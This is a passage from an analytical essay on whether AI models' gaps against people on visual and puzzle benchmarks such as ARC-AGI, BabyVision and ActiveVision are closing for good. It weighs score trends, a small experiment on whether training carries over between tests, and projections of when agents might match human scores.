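The record suggests that a given counterexample will date quickly. Models have reached or nearly reached the human rate on three of the five tests, and Astra has done so on a fourth with the right harness. People who study these failures closely have also overestimated how long they would last. ARC Prize expected AI agents to keep needing more actions than people even after the agents could solve the games. Philip L wrote in 2024 that his test measured more than embarrassing blips that a little extra training could remove, and that models would reliably get stuck on it. Fourteen months later, Gemini 3 Pro scored within eight points of people.

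These five tests probably make gaps seem to close faster than they do on average. Their makers wanted tasks that models failed, which lowers the first scores, and companies choose which results to publish when they launch a model. ActiveVision and HumanSightBench can't yet be used to measure how long a gap lasts, because each has only one set of results.

The opposing view is that the failures move from one test to the next as models improve. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version of its test as designed to be "easy for humans, hard for AI", and scores have dropped back towards zero with each new version. For example, o3 scored at most 3% on ARC-AGI-2 after scoring 53% on ARC-AGI-1. In January 2026, the month BabyVision appeared, *KidVis* (2026) introduced another test of basic visual skills, on which six- and seven-year-olds scored 95 and GPT-5 scored 67. ActiveVision followed in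 July, when companies were reporting near-human scores on BabyVision.

For abstract puzzles, this policy has become harder to carry out. One person who attempted all 100 private ARC-AGI-1 tasks solved 98, whereas an average person may solve about half of ARC-AGI-2 and finishes fewer than half of the games in ARC-AGI-3. The typical time has grown from about two minutes for a puzzle to eight for a game. A game has many levels, so the two times aren't directly comparable, but the tasks have clearly become harder for people. ARC Prize has maintained a gap between people and models partly by making the tasks harder for people too, which suggests that really easy grid puzzles that models fail are running out. The gap has also closed faster with ARC-AGI-3 than it did with ARC-AGI-2.

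Failures on picture tasks have followed a different pattern. BabyVision and ActiveVision, which came out six months later, both involve counting, comparing and following lines, and people score slightly higher on ActiveVision. With tools, Claude Fable 5 scored 90.5% on BabyVision but 50.6% on ActiveVision, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 81.2% and 24.7%. Fable 5 therefore came within four points of adults on BabyVision but was 45 points behind them on ActiveVision.

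### Whether training carries over

These two views predict different results when a model trains on one test and then takes another test of the same skill. If a gap closes because models acquire the skill, the score on the second test should rise too. If companies only close the gaps they know about, that score should stay low until someone trains the model on the second test.

Chen and colleagues ran a small version of this experiment. They collected 1,400 training questions in the style of BabyVision and used reinforcement learning to train an open model with eight billion parameters on them. The model improved on the training questions and on others held back from the same collection. On BabyVision itself, its score rose only from 13.1% to 17.9%. Scores rose a lot on some types of question, such as completing a flat pattern (from 23.3% to 45.0%), but fell slightly on visual tracking, which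 includes mazes and tangled lines (from 10.8% to 9.6%).

Chen and colleagues suspect that this kind of training mostly teaches a model to reason at greater length in words, which does little to help it follow a line. Their result is only weak evidence that the training doesn't carry over easily. The model was small, and even before training it scored 34.2% on the training questions, much higher than on BabyVision. A large model trained on far more data might learn something more general.

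A high score on one test can come from narrow training. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network of 75 million parameters, tiny by current standards, that was trained only on ARC puzzles. It solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks but only about 17% of ARC-AGI-2. ARC-AGI-2 is harder for everyone, so the drop doesn't prove that none of its skill carried over. But the network's 76% isn't a sign of broad ability, even though it is higher than o3's score.

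The best evidence for carry-over is Astra's near-perfect score on games that ARC Prize had kept private. OpenAI may well have trained Astra on similar games, but Astra can't have learned those particular ones from the public set. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports that François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, said at the launch that a rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards AGI. After scores rose, ARC Prize called it meaningful progress towards generalization, but noted that the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike most of the real world. The score shows that Astra can learn new games of this kind, but not that the same ability helps with photographs.

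Clocks would allow a cleaner experiment. *How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks* traces many errors to models' difficulty extending a pointer's line to the labels. They read a pointer almost perfectly when its tip reaches the labels, but their accuracy drops sharply when the tip stops short, as an hour hand's does. Pressure gauges, compasses and speedometers should cause the same errors, so researchers could train a model on clocks alone and then test it on gauges. The results would show whether it had learned to extend a line or only to read clocks.

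ActiveVision offers another test of whether such gaps are temporary. The Claude Fable 5 agent scored 50.6%, and its log-odds of success would have to rise by about 3.2 to match the human score of 96.1%. On BabyVision, the log-odds rose by 2.3 in six months, with some help from Python. At that pace, agents would match people on ActiveVision around spring 2027. If they improve only as fast as computer-use agents have, with their horizon doubling every four to five months and their log-odds rising by 0.6 per doubling, they would match people roughly between spring and autumn 2028. A score still near 50% by then would be strong evidence that this gap is not temporary. A score near 96% would need to be checked on tangled ropes and crowded scenes drawn by a different group, because companies could train on pictures from ActiveVision's own programs.
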